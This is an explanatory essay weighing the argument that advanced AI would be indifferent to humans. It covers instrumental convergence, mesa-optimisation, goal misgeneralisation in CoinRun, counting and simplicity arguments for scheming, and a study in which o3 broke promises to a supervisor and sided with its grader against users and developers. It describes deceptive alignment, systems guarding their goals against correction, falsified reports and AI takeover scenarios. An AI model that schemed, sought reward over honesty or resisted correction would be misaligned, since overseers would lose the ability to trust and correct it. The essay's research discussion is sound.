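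The objection also applies to the small example. If the goal did not distinguish between end states Y and Z, they would have the same value. The agent would then be comparing two draws instead of three, and staying on would be best only half the time. So the figure of two in three depends on how the modeller divides up the world. Omohundro's argument doesn't have this weakness. His robot avoids being off because no chess happens while it is off, however many states the modeller counts that as, and it would avoid Dreamland for the same reason.

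Thorstad's other main argument does not count against premise 4, because it relies on some concern for others, which a strictly indifferent system lacks. He says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly observe that a state can seek power without obliterating its neighbours, perhaps because it gives at least some weight to the people who live there. Both examples are good reasons to doubt that every power-seeking system would pursue power regardless of the consequences, but the second also relies on some concern for others.

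### Whether an advanced system would maximise anything

The examples so far mostly involve goals that a system can never finish. Many goals can be finished, and Wolfram for one doubts that an arbitrary goal would be lethal. Bostrom considered a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check that there were 32 and that they met the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but a machine that maximises the probability of success and has no better use for the resources would keep checking for even a minute improvement. This argument is correct for that machine, but it fails if using extra resources has drawbacks for the machine that outweigh the value of the checks, or if the goal is only to be 99 per cent sure.

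Impatience could make an AI either less or more likely to harm humans. A system that heavily discounts the future has little reason to invest in technology that will take decades to produce benefits. But Christiano pointed out that such a system might also be unwilling to delay expanding until it found a way that kept the Earth habitable. Bostrom noted that discounting does not necessarily stop expansion either, because a system that cares less about resources it will get in a million years also cares less about the resources it will have to use then to get them.

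Omohundro thought that an advanced system would have a goal that it maximises, because anything else wastes resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles for ever, using up time and money without ending up anywhere better. According to a theorem in economics, an agent avoids all such losses only if it behaves as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Omohundro expected a system that could rewrite itself to look for the flaws that cause these losses and remove them, at least where this did not take too many resources.

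Bostrom was less sure that a system would need to be so consistent. An agent with inconsistent probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but if it never meets one, or never bets, it loses little from the inconsistency and saves effort. A consistent system also need not be dangerous. If its only preference were to carry out the latest request and then stop, it would have no circular preferences and no reason to acquire vast resources. The theorem limits how preferences can fit together, but not what they are about. Gallow asks why an intelligent machine should have desires at all, when so much existing technology works without them.

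Even if a system has goals, it might not defend them. Omohundro and Bostrom thought that it usually would, which would put it in conflict with anyone who tried to correct it. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that goal when it fails to take the means. A commenter on the paper replied that AIs will plausibly judge future outcomes by their present values anyway, since humans roughly do so and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that don't. If so, whether a system protects its goals depends on how people build it, and commercial demand for agents that can carry out long projects is a reason to expect goals that last at least as long as the project.

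### Whether the system has enough power

Bostrom's own conclusion was about a superintelligence with no serious rivals. He allowed that competition would complicate matters in ways that no one yet fully understood. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach a similar view. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may not help much with prediction, because we can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, one option might bring more factories and the other more computers, and an agent that makes paperclips would rank them differently from one that calculates pi. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would bring both.

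Less powerful AI systems are not always safer for people. Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover is a war between AI systems, in which a few days' head start, or resources seized from people, could decide who wins. He also thinks a fairly weak system might kill a lot of people while taking over, because it could not be sure of controlling them otherwise. Soares doubts there would be long fights over resources, since he expects a single system to gain a decisive advantage quickly. People die on either view, but Christiano considers death through pure indifference and a search for resources less likely than death through a war between systems.

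Indifference seems to lead to harm if an AI has decisive power and maximises a long-term goal. Such an AI would gain from taking the land, energy and matter that people depend on, and would have nothing to weigh against that gain. An AI with a limited goal would have reason to do the same only if taking extra resources required almost no effort or risk. If its goal were short-term, harming people would have to help it soon, and if it lacked decisive power, force would have to serve its goal better than cooperation.

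## The difference between what training selects for and what a system learns to want

According to premise 2, training does not reliably give systems the goals it selects for. If it did, developers could make an AI care about people by selecting for that.

Suppose that x is a situation in training, such as a question or a level of a video game, and that R(x, θ) is the score that a system with weights θ earns in it. Training looks for weights that make

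S(θ) = the average of R(x, θ) over the training situations

as high as possible. R is the selected objective. If the resulting system steers towards anything, call that O, the learned objective. O doesn't appear in the formula. Training can affect it only through what the system does in the situations that training covers. Two systems that behave in the same way in all of those situations get the same S, even if they have different goals and would behave differently elsewhere.

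Suppose developers train a medical assistant, and doctors score its answers. One version tries to give correct advice, another tries to give advice the doctors will approve of, and a third tries to sound like the standard textbook. If the doctors never make mistakes and the textbook is always right, all three score equally well. Their answers can differ when a doctor is wrong, or when a patient has a disease discovered after the textbook was published. Developers can add such cases to the training, which will rule out some versions, but they can't add every case the assistant will meet. Which of the remaining versions they get depends on something other than the score, such as a tendency of training to find simple solutions.

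### Systems that learn to search

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger and colleagues, introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well by some objective represented inside the system. The product of an optimisation process need not be an optimiser. Engineers may have optimised a bottle cap for keeping water in, but the cap doesn't search for anything. A program that has memorised the right turn at every junction of a maze isn't an optimiser either, but one that searches a stored map for the shortest route is. When training produces an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" being a rough Greek opposite of "meta") and its goal the mesa-objective.

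"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) gives reasons to expect training to produce systems that search for plans that serve an objective. A set of habits has to include a response for each kind of situation, but a search procedure can work out a response to a situation it has never encountered. This advantage grows as the tasks become more varied. A general procedure can also be more compact than a long list of habits. But searching takes computation every time, so training may favor habits on tasks that call for quick answers. In 2019 this was mostly conjecture. Language models that write out several plans and compare them before acting fit the description much better than anything available then, although they may not have one stable objective that all of their plans serve.

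A mesa-objective can go wrong by being a stand-in for the objective that training selects for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that training selects for leaving floors clean, but that learns to value sweeping dusty floors. It does well in training, but later finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again, and does so. They also describe a more worrying possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a system understands what training selects for and scores well on purpose so that training doesn't change its actual goal.

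They distinguish outer alignment, which concerns the gap between the selected objective and what developers intend, from inner alignment, which concerns the gap between the selected objective and the one the system learns. Soares drew much the same distinction between choosing a target one would regret and missing a good one.

### What reward does to a system

People often describe reinforcement learning as giving a system rewards that it then tries to get. Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorem, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this is misleading. In the most common methods, the program that runs the training makes an adjustment of roughly this form after each action:

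change in θ = step size × A × (the direction that makes the action more probable),

where A measures how much better the action scored than expected. A determines how far the weights move, and in which direction, and then it has done its work. The system need never receive A as an input. A dog breeder's scorecard similarly affects which puppies are born, although no dog has ever read it.

If a robot is rewarded for picking up litter, and part of its network happens to make grabbing more likely when litter is near, training strengthens that part because grabbing then earns reward. The robot acquires a tendency concerning litter, and nothing in the process requires it to represent reward. Turner calls a system a true "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward, for example the reward for eating a pizza over the pizza itself. He expected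 reinforcement learning not to produce systems that mainly value their own reward signal. In a note added in 2023, he limited the argument to methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without first building a model of the environment.

Critics answered that the limit doesn't hold, because a simple training method can produce weights that carry out a more complicated one. The trained network might itself learn to predict what will earn reward and plan accordingly. So Turner's point shows that reward need not become the system's goal, but doesn't rule it out. For premise 2, the important point is that rewarding a system whenever people fare well does not by itself make their welfare its goal.

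### The evolutionary example

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the example of natural selection, which kept genes that left more copies of themselves. In the notation above, R is the number of copies and the training situations are our ancestors' environments. Sugar was scarce there and usually came with other nutrients, and sex regularly led to children. A taste for sweetness and a desire for sex therefore spread genes about as well as a desire for as many descendants as possible would have, without requiring anyone to understand heredity.

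The difference became visible when circumstances changed. Besides sucralose, people now have contraception, which allows sex without children. Most people who use it know how reproduction works, and many also know that evolution selected their ancestors for it, but they don't see this as a reason to have more children. Very few men are eager to donate to sperm banks, though doing so could give them many more genetic children. If an AI were like this, it could understand exactly what its developers had selected for and still not want it. This fits the argument for the orthogonality thesis, in which learning more facts changes an agent's predictions but not its values.

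Evolution did give people some desires that favor reproduction, though. Many people want children, most parents love theirs, and there are now more than eight billion of us. If selecting an AI for human welfare worked about as well, the AI would care about something connected with human welfare, but the connection might last only until the AI found a way to get that thing without improving welfare.

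Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison is a bad one. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he mainly objects to using evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but his objections apply to goals as well. Evolution selected genomes, not the contents of anyone's mind. A human genome has about three billion letters and can store at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to specify the hundred trillion or more connections in a brain. The genome specifies a learning process, including circuits that make certain experiences rewarding, and each person acquires goals by learning over a lifetime. If so, training a network resembles the learning within one lifetime, while evolution resembles the developers' choice of a network design and a scoring rule.

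Given this, the example shows learning working as one would expect. Sweet food sets off the brain's reward circuits, and people who eat it come to want it. Modern people like ice cream because they have eaten it, not because they acquired a desire for fruit on the savannah and then misapplied it. Developers who didn't want an AI to acquire an equivalent taste could avoid rewarding the AI for the equivalent of eating ice cream.

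Pope also argued that evolution was a very crude way to influence minds. In a passage quoted in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to him, he says that animals collectively take billions of learning steps during their lives, but when they die "all of the accumulated products of within lifetime learning are lost". Selection can only slightly shift the balance of traits before the next generation begins. Training, by contrast, makes lasting changes to the weights that produce the behaviour. The reply argues that this picture of evolutionary history is misleading because some learning does survive, as when young songbirds learn songs from older ones. But this objection mainly concerns how quickly abilities can build up, and Pope could accept it and still keep his point about goals.

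Another difference is that developers can test a model in new situations and correct it, while evolution had no designer to do this for early humans. This advantage is important but limited. Like evolution, developers select mostly on behaviour, since they can't yet read a model's goals from its weights with any confidence, and they can test only the situations they think of.

Even on Pope's preferred comparison, people don't simply want what rewards them. Someone who knows that heroin would be intensely rewarding may refuse to try it because of what it would do to their family. This is Turner's point applied to people, and whether it is good or bad depends on what they value instead. Evolution did produce minds that don't want what it selected for, but it is poor evidence about how often this would happen with AI, because AI training selects differently and developers are trying to get a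 particular result.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent that failed in this way. The agent was trained on CoinRun, a simple platform game with randomly generated levels, in which the player jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies to reach a coin. It earned its reward by getting the coin. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" called for the same behaviour.

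Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still cleared the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation rather than incompetence, because the agent kept its skill but used it for something other than what had earned it reward.

Putting the coin in a random place in only a few per cent of the training levels made the agent much less likely to miss it. The failure came from an ambiguity in the training, which these levels reduced.

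In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so it was useful to collect every one. When the researchers supplied more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for, treating a means as an end. This matters for the argument about resources and survival because a system could come to value both for their own sake if they had been useful throughout its training.

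These agents were tiny by present standards. Saying that one of them "wanted" to reach the end of the level may overstate what it learned, since a habit of moving right would explain most of its behavior. The agents had also never encountered a coin outside the game. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about coins, games and what people usually mean by an instruction, so it might resolve such ambiguities more like a person would. The experiment is best read as showing that the problem occurs in practice when training does not separate two goals.

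### Models that learn what the grader wants

Unlike the CoinRun agent, a language model can also learn the goal of scoring well, because it can represent the process that scores it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The researchers work at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

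Reward-seeking is sometimes easy to see. In one test, a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt revealed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model decided to disregard the user and satisfy the grader. But models do not always write down their reasons, and what they write does not always match what they do. Behaviour alone is usually no better as evidence, because a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developers' intentions do the same thing when the grader rewards what the developers intend.

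Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed about its grader and observed whether its behaviour changed too. Simply stating the grader's preferences in the prompt would not have worked well, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or suspect a test. They instead gave the model further training on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers. For example, these might describe a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. A second copy of the model got documents with the preferences swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

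grader gap = (rate of style f when the grader wants f and leadership does not) − (rate of style f when leadership wants f and the grader does not).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents include an opposing party because of a failure in earlier trials, when they described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain style, inferred that leadership must support European law, and adopted the style.

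To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. For the version trained to please graders, it was 81 percentage points when users wanted the opposite. The measure matched the training less well for the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three other sets of tasks. The researchers suspect that their training had not fully overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

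They then tested four versions of o3 saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run, making 36 altered copies of each. The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew as training went on. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and leadership, changed less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to documents in general. The increase was clear on short programming tasks, but results on some other tasks were mixed, for reasons nobody knows.

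Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but the job then turned out to be impossible without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
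| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference from the grader. Over training, the model's honesty came to depend more on the grader, rather than simply declining. In the right-hand column, the late version mostly kept its promise even though leadership supposedly wanted the task done at any cost. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

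The versions of o3 in this experiment came from a training run meant to increase capabilities, without any safety training. Current methods include safety training, so the experiment does not directly measure what they produce by default. The result also may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project published on 4 December, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 is smaller than o3 and probably went through much less of this training, which might explain the difference, but one failed replication is not enough to tell.

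The o3 results don't directly contradict Turner. A model can try to satisfy its grader as a means to some other end, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count this as reward-seeking too. They also didn't test whether the model would give up everything else for the reward signal itself. Turner has also pointed out that language models mostly cheat by finding unintended solutions, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into the code, which doesn't require caring about reward. Still, the late version of o3 reasoned about what the grader would accept and acted on its conclusion against its developers' supposed wishes. Anyone who took Turner's essay to mean that training would leave models uninterested in their graders should now be much less confident.

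### Which motives training makes more common

Some people predict that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake. Others expect a patchwork of tendencies that training has shaped for particular contexts, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) points out that these predictions share a justification, which is that an AI with any of these motives would behave in ways that score highly. It proposes comparing the motives by thinking of training as selecting among them according to the behaviour each one causes.

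A coding agent will write good code if it wants its programs to work. It will also do so if it wants the grader's approval, or if it wants influence in ten years' time and realises that an AI that scores poorly won't survive until then. The selection model doesn't predict which of these motives will win when they lead to equal scores. Under the model, differences would come from situations where one motive would have scored better than another, and from how common each motive was to begin with.

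The third agent, which behaves well to have influence later, may be at a disadvantage because it has to work out each time that scoring well serves its long-term goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that if training never uses the part of this reasoning that would tell the agent when to stop cooperating, that part might gradually be lost, leaving an agent that wants to score well and has no further plan. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, notes that the behavioral selection model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its motives and changes them, which could matter more than training for a very capable system.

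The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts numbers to a similar idea borrowed from population genetics. It starts from a model that has learned to imitate good answers and has not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Suppose a behaviour appears in a fraction π of the model's attempts, and that Ā is its average advantage, meaning how far above the average for the same task it scores. Each batch of training then increases the behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by

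c × π × Ā,

where c is a constant of the training method. If the behaviour scores g standard deviations better than the alternatives, its average advantage is (1 − π) × g, because the average it has to beat already includes it. The increase is therefore c × π × (1 − π) × g. A behaviour that appears in 1 per cent of attempts gains about 0.01 × c × g, while one that appears in half of them gains 0.25 × c × g, or 25 times as much. A rare behaviour spreads slowly even if it scores well, then speeds up, and slows again once it is nearly universal.

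Two consequences bear on premise 2. First, a behaviour that never occurs can't spread, however well it would have scored, so the model's initial behaviour matters. The report found that a behaviour's prevalence before reinforcement learning helped predict its prevalence afterwards, but that prevalence and advantage together predicted it better. Second, if two motives produce the same behaviour, g is zero between them, and neither gains on the other except through chance or side effects. On this account, the rise of reward-seeking in o3 suggests that on some of its training tasks, a model that thought about its grader scored better than one that thought only about the task.

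Training can produce reward-seeking even when the tasks are well designed. A habit that helps with spreadsheets earns reinforcement only on spreadsheet tasks, but working out what the grader will reward helps on every task. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model in which reward-seeking reasoning competes with behaviours that score well without considering reward. In this model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win, even if it starts out very rare. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line when the starting rarity and the variety are both on logarithmic scales, so multiplying the variety by about the same factor each time offsets each halving of the starting probability.

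Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, makes a similar prediction. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common, and the researchers checked it against several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward.

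Training on more varied tasks, the obvious remedy, may not fix this problem. It worked in CoinRun because levels with the coin elsewhere separated reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level. Varied tasks separate a sincere motive from reward-seeking only when the grader makes mistakes, and in those cases the reward-seeker gets the better score. Developers who respond to each odd failure by adding more kinds of task may therefore get a model that seeks reward more strongly, even though it has fewer odd failures.

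### Two routes to indifference

Indifference can therefore arise whether or not a system learns the objective it was trained for. Even if developers select for human welfare, using a score that measures it well, the system may learn a different objective, as the CoinRun agent did, and give welfare no weight.

Alternatively, the learned objective may closely match the selected one, but the selected one may not be human welfare. Training usually rewards whatever a grader approves, such as a program that passes its tests or an answer that a second model predicts people would like. A system that learned to want only the grader's approval would have w = 0 in the earlier formula, G + w × H, with that approval as its G. It would be kind to people only as long as it expected a grader to reward kindness. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which accompanies a well-known scenario about the near future of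 AI, lists both outcomes for its fictional system Agent-3. The system might come to want a high score on whatever metric its developers use, or it might want things that merely correlated with high scores in training.

In the second case, premise 2 is false as stated, because training has instilled the goal it selected for. The argument survives if we replace the premise with the broader claim that training does not reliably instil concern for human welfare, either because the system learns a goal other than the one selected for or because the score measured something other than that concern. This claim is easier to defend because it requires only one of the two failures. It also shows that better methods of instilling a selected goal would not be enough, and might make things worse if that goal were a grader's approval.

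Neither failure is inevitable. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved its models' behaviour on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. It also reports that the improvement held up under adversarial pressure. These results suggest that training can teach more than narrow tricks, and that good behaviour can spread beyond what was trained, as other experiments have found misbehaviour can.

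It is harder to say what such a model has learned to want. Benchmarks are graded too, so a reward-seeker that recognised one could do well on it, and Højmark and colleagues warn that safety training might only teach a model where good behaviour is rewarded. Researchers could learn more by repeating their experiment on a model before and after the beneficial training. If the model kept its promises whatever it believed about the grader, that would be much better evidence than a higher score that its goals had changed.

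## How many of the goals that fit the training would leave humans out

As the medical assistant example showed, something besides the score has to decide which of several equally successful goals a system ends up with. Researchers call this factor the inductive bias of the training method. Evan Hubinger, who led the work on learned optimisation, gave an example in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* Suppose a network learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. It could do this equally well by colour or by shape, but when someone then swaps the colours, the network always goes by colour.

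According to premise 3, most of the goals that training could produce give human welfare no weight. This supports a prediction of indifference only if the inductive bias of training does not favour the goals that do give it weight.

### The counting argument

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the argument for schemers, which are deceptively aligned systems that play along in training to gain power later. A schemer that wanted as many stamps as possible in the long run would give the same answers in training as one that wanted gold coins. So once a system is able to scheme, almost any long-term goal fits the training, however varied. A system that does not scheme needs a goal that produces high scores more directly, such as wanting to help or wanting reward, and far fewer goals do that.

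In the strict version of the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. In the hazy version, there are "lots of ways" to produce one, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith prefers the hazy version but admits it is "not especially principled". He puts the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its own situation, and has had ordinary pre-training and post-training on varied long tasks.

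This is an estimate of scheming, which is different from indifference. A schemer could be scheming on behalf of people, and a system that wanted only its grader's approval would be indifferent to people without scheming. But the two are closely connected, because if training doesn't limit what a schemer wants, it will probably want something unrelated to human welfare, as most possible goals are.

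Hubinger makes a similar argument based on how much information it takes to specify each system. He imagines a system made of a model of the world, a procedure for making plans, and a goal. Any system that does well on hard tasks needs roughly the same first two parts, so only the goal makes one system more complicated than another. A system that directly values what its developers want must contain a full specification of it. A system could instead contain only a pointer, which is an instruction to find out what the developers want and do it. Pointers can go wrong, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees and that happens to be a person. A schemer needs only the shortest possible long-term goal. If developers ask for something more complicated, the full specification gets longer but the schemer's goal does not. Hubinger's best guess was therefore that training favours schemers,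 although he doubted that real models divide so neatly into three parts.

### Why counting would rule out learning

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn. They describe a network trained on 992 examples of adding numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that agree with all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions get nearly every other sum wrong. If training picked one at random, the network would be useless on new problems, but it learned to add.

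Training can also reach the bad functions when it rewards them. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for fitting their training data but failing on new data. The resulting networks had weights quite close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a smaller example in which the whole calculation fits on one line. An unknown function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. We have seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and want to know what it does to 0. Each of the 16 inputs we haven't seen could go to any of 19 outputs, so 19<sup>16</sup> functions fit the observations. Exactly 19<sup>15</sup> of them turn 0 into 0. If all the functions are equally likely, then

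P(0 becomes 0, given the observations) = 19<sup>15</sup> / 19<sup>16</sup> = 1/19,

which is what it was before we had seen anything. Observing more inputs would not help. Any method that learns must therefore favour some functions over others before it sees the data. Neural networks do learn, so we can't find out what they will probably do by counting the functions that fit.

### What counts as one goal

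Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which is unrelated to indifference to people. It is the rule that we should treat all possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for the six faces of a die because people make dice so that each face is equally likely to come up. If we applied it to all the angles at which a die could come to rest, we would predict that dice often end up balanced on a corner.

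*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, which involves an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle. If we draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another, the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what we mean by "random". The probability is 1/3 if we choose the two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc.

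The share of goals that leave people out also depends on how we pick the goals. If we choose what a system values by opening a dictionary at random, almost every goal will leave people out. But if we use the formula G + w × H from earlier and pick w at random from all the numbers between −1 and 1, the probability that w is exactly zero is zero. Half of all systems then care about people to some degree, and the other half are hostile to them. Neither method resembles training, and they lead to opposite conclusions about premise 3.

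A commenter on the post replied that some ways of dividing up the possibilities are more reasonable than others, and that friendly goals are rare in almost all of them unless someone deliberately puts in a lot of specific information. The author answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution often produces legs because they are useful. The commenter is probably right about minds that nobody has selected. Training, however, puts in a lot of specific information about people, and the commenter allowed for this. The commenter's figures, made up for illustration, gave an astronomically small chance of friendliness for a random network, about 20 per cent for one built on a pre-trained model, and perhaps 50 per cent after post-training. So even though the commenter defends counting possible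 goals, the chance of friendliness on this view depends almost entirely on the details of training.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that a system contains a separate goal that could be counted. They imagine a hospital planning program that asks a language model for many possible plans and picks the one that a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. One could call avoiding lawsuits the program's inner goal. They argue that if it considered more and more plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the second network, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers. This is a good reason to doubt that every system with a scoring procedure inside it will scheme. It is a weaker reason to doubt that such systems will be indifferent to people, since the plan in this example leaves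 patients without their operations.

They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, far below Carlsmith's figure. But refuting an argument for scheming doesn't by itself justify such a low number. They also rely on claims about what networks tend to learn. For example, they claim that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing a subtle sign that it was no longer being watched.

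### Weighing goals by their length

Hubinger and others replied that a counting argument need not treat all functions as equally likely. One can instead count the ways of building a system that computes each function, and some functions can be built in many more ways than others.

Suppose a program is a string of L bits, each 0 or 1, and that a certain function needs only the first n of them. The other L − n bits can be anything, so 2<sup>L − n</sup> different strings compute the function. That is a fraction

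2<sup>L − n</sup> / 2<sup>L</sup> = 2<sup>−n</sup>

of all the strings. Each extra bit that a function needs halves its share. Counting programs therefore amounts to using a simplicity prior, and a simplicity prior predicts that networks can learn to add. The rule for addition is short, whereas a function that gets 992 sums right and the rest wrong in no particular pattern takes an enormous amount of information to write down. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin".

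This repairs the argument, but the number of goals no longer settles the matter. Suppose that one caring goal and a thousand indifferent ones all fit the training, and that each indifferent goal takes ten more bits to describe. If the caring goal has length n, the combined weight of the others is

1000 × 2<sup>−(n + 10)</sup> = (1000/1024) × 2<sup>−n</sup> ≈ 0.98 × 2<sup>−n</sup>.

The thousand indifferent goals together weigh slightly less than the single caring one. But the result is very sensitive to the assumed lengths:

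| Extra bits needed by each of the 1,000 indifferent goals | Their combined weight, if the caring goal weighs 1 | Probability of the caring goal |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (each is shorter than the caring goal) | 1,024,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 31 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.98 | 51% |
| 15 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 20 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

If each indifferent goal needs 15 extra bits instead of 5, near-certain indifference becomes near-certain concern. Five bits is roughly enough information to pick out one letter of the alphabet, and nobody can measure the length of a goal that precisely. The result also depends on how many indifferent goals there are. A million of them, each needing 20 extra bits, would again weigh almost as much as the one caring goal.

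Hubinger thinks the calculation makes a bad outcome more likely than a good one, and describes developers as some number of bits "underwater". If they are 10 bits underwater, the odds against a good outcome are about a thousand to one, and he thinks a fairly simple change to training might overcome them. If they are 10,000 bits underwater, they may have to redesign training from scratch. He does not know which number is closer to the truth.

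The lengths also depend on the language in which we describe the goals. Ebtekar and colleagues compare two functions that fit their three observations. One returns x unchanged, and the other returns

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

keeping only the remainder after dividing by 19. The first turns 0 into 0 and the second turns 0 into 9. The first looks simpler to us, but in a language with a single symbol for the second, the second could be just as short. Theorists often ignore such differences, because changing languages alters every length by at most a fixed amount. For very long descriptions a fixed amount hardly matters, but in the table a difference of ten bits reverses the verdict.

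### What training is known to favour

Experiments show that ordinary neural networks favour simple functions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical discussion of the theory behind simplicity priors, describes an experiment in which Mingard and colleagues set a network's weights at random and looked at which functions resulted. The functions took true-or-false inputs and gave a true-or-false output. Simple functions came up more often than complex ones, and the distribution used for the random weights made little difference. But *Solomonoff induction* rejects the idea that networks therefore follow a single universal simplicity prior, and urges researchers to work out which assumptions are built into the networks.

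*Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists further evidence that networks favour simple functions, including a finding that they first learn something close to a straight-line rule and then more complex ones. It also mentions networks that researchers designed to favour complex functions, so the preference for simplicity depends on the network's design.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, offers a theoretical explanation. Developers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step of training. Musat considers networks that run the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with a fixed number of digits. Let K be the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Musat proves that, as K grows, the smallest total size of weights that can compute the function becomes proportional to

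K / log₂ K.

Keeping the weights small therefore favours short programs. However, the theorem describes the best possible network, and training may not find it. The result also does not carry over to random weights. When Musat drew the weights of ever larger networks of this kind independently at random, either hardly any of the networks had small weights or hardly any produced output.

More data can outweigh the preference for simplicity. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026), Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues treat learning as an attempt to make the following sum as small as possible:

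bits needed to describe the rule + bits needed to describe the data, given the rule.

A crude rule has a short description but leaves more of the data unexplained, so a more complex rule becomes the better choice only when there are enough examples to make up for its extra length. Marty and colleagues found that the features networks relied on changed in the order this theory predicts. To apply the theory to goals, suppose that caring about patients takes ten more bits to describe than sounding sympathetic, and that each training case in which the two differ adds two bits to the total description length for sounding sympathetic. After five such cases the totals are equal, and after six the total for caring is shorter. This is why a few levels with the coin in a different place did so much to correct the CoinRun agent, although countless strange rules also fit those levels.

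A schemer would not have this disadvantage, since it makes no avoidable mistakes in training, but it has others. Hubinger grants that the reasoning behind its good behaviour takes extra computation, but doubts that this will make schemers much less likely. Networks that use as little computation as possible tend to do badly on new data, so developers have reason to move away from them. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, adds that the extra reasoning might take up parameters (weights), which would make the schemer more complicated as well as slower.

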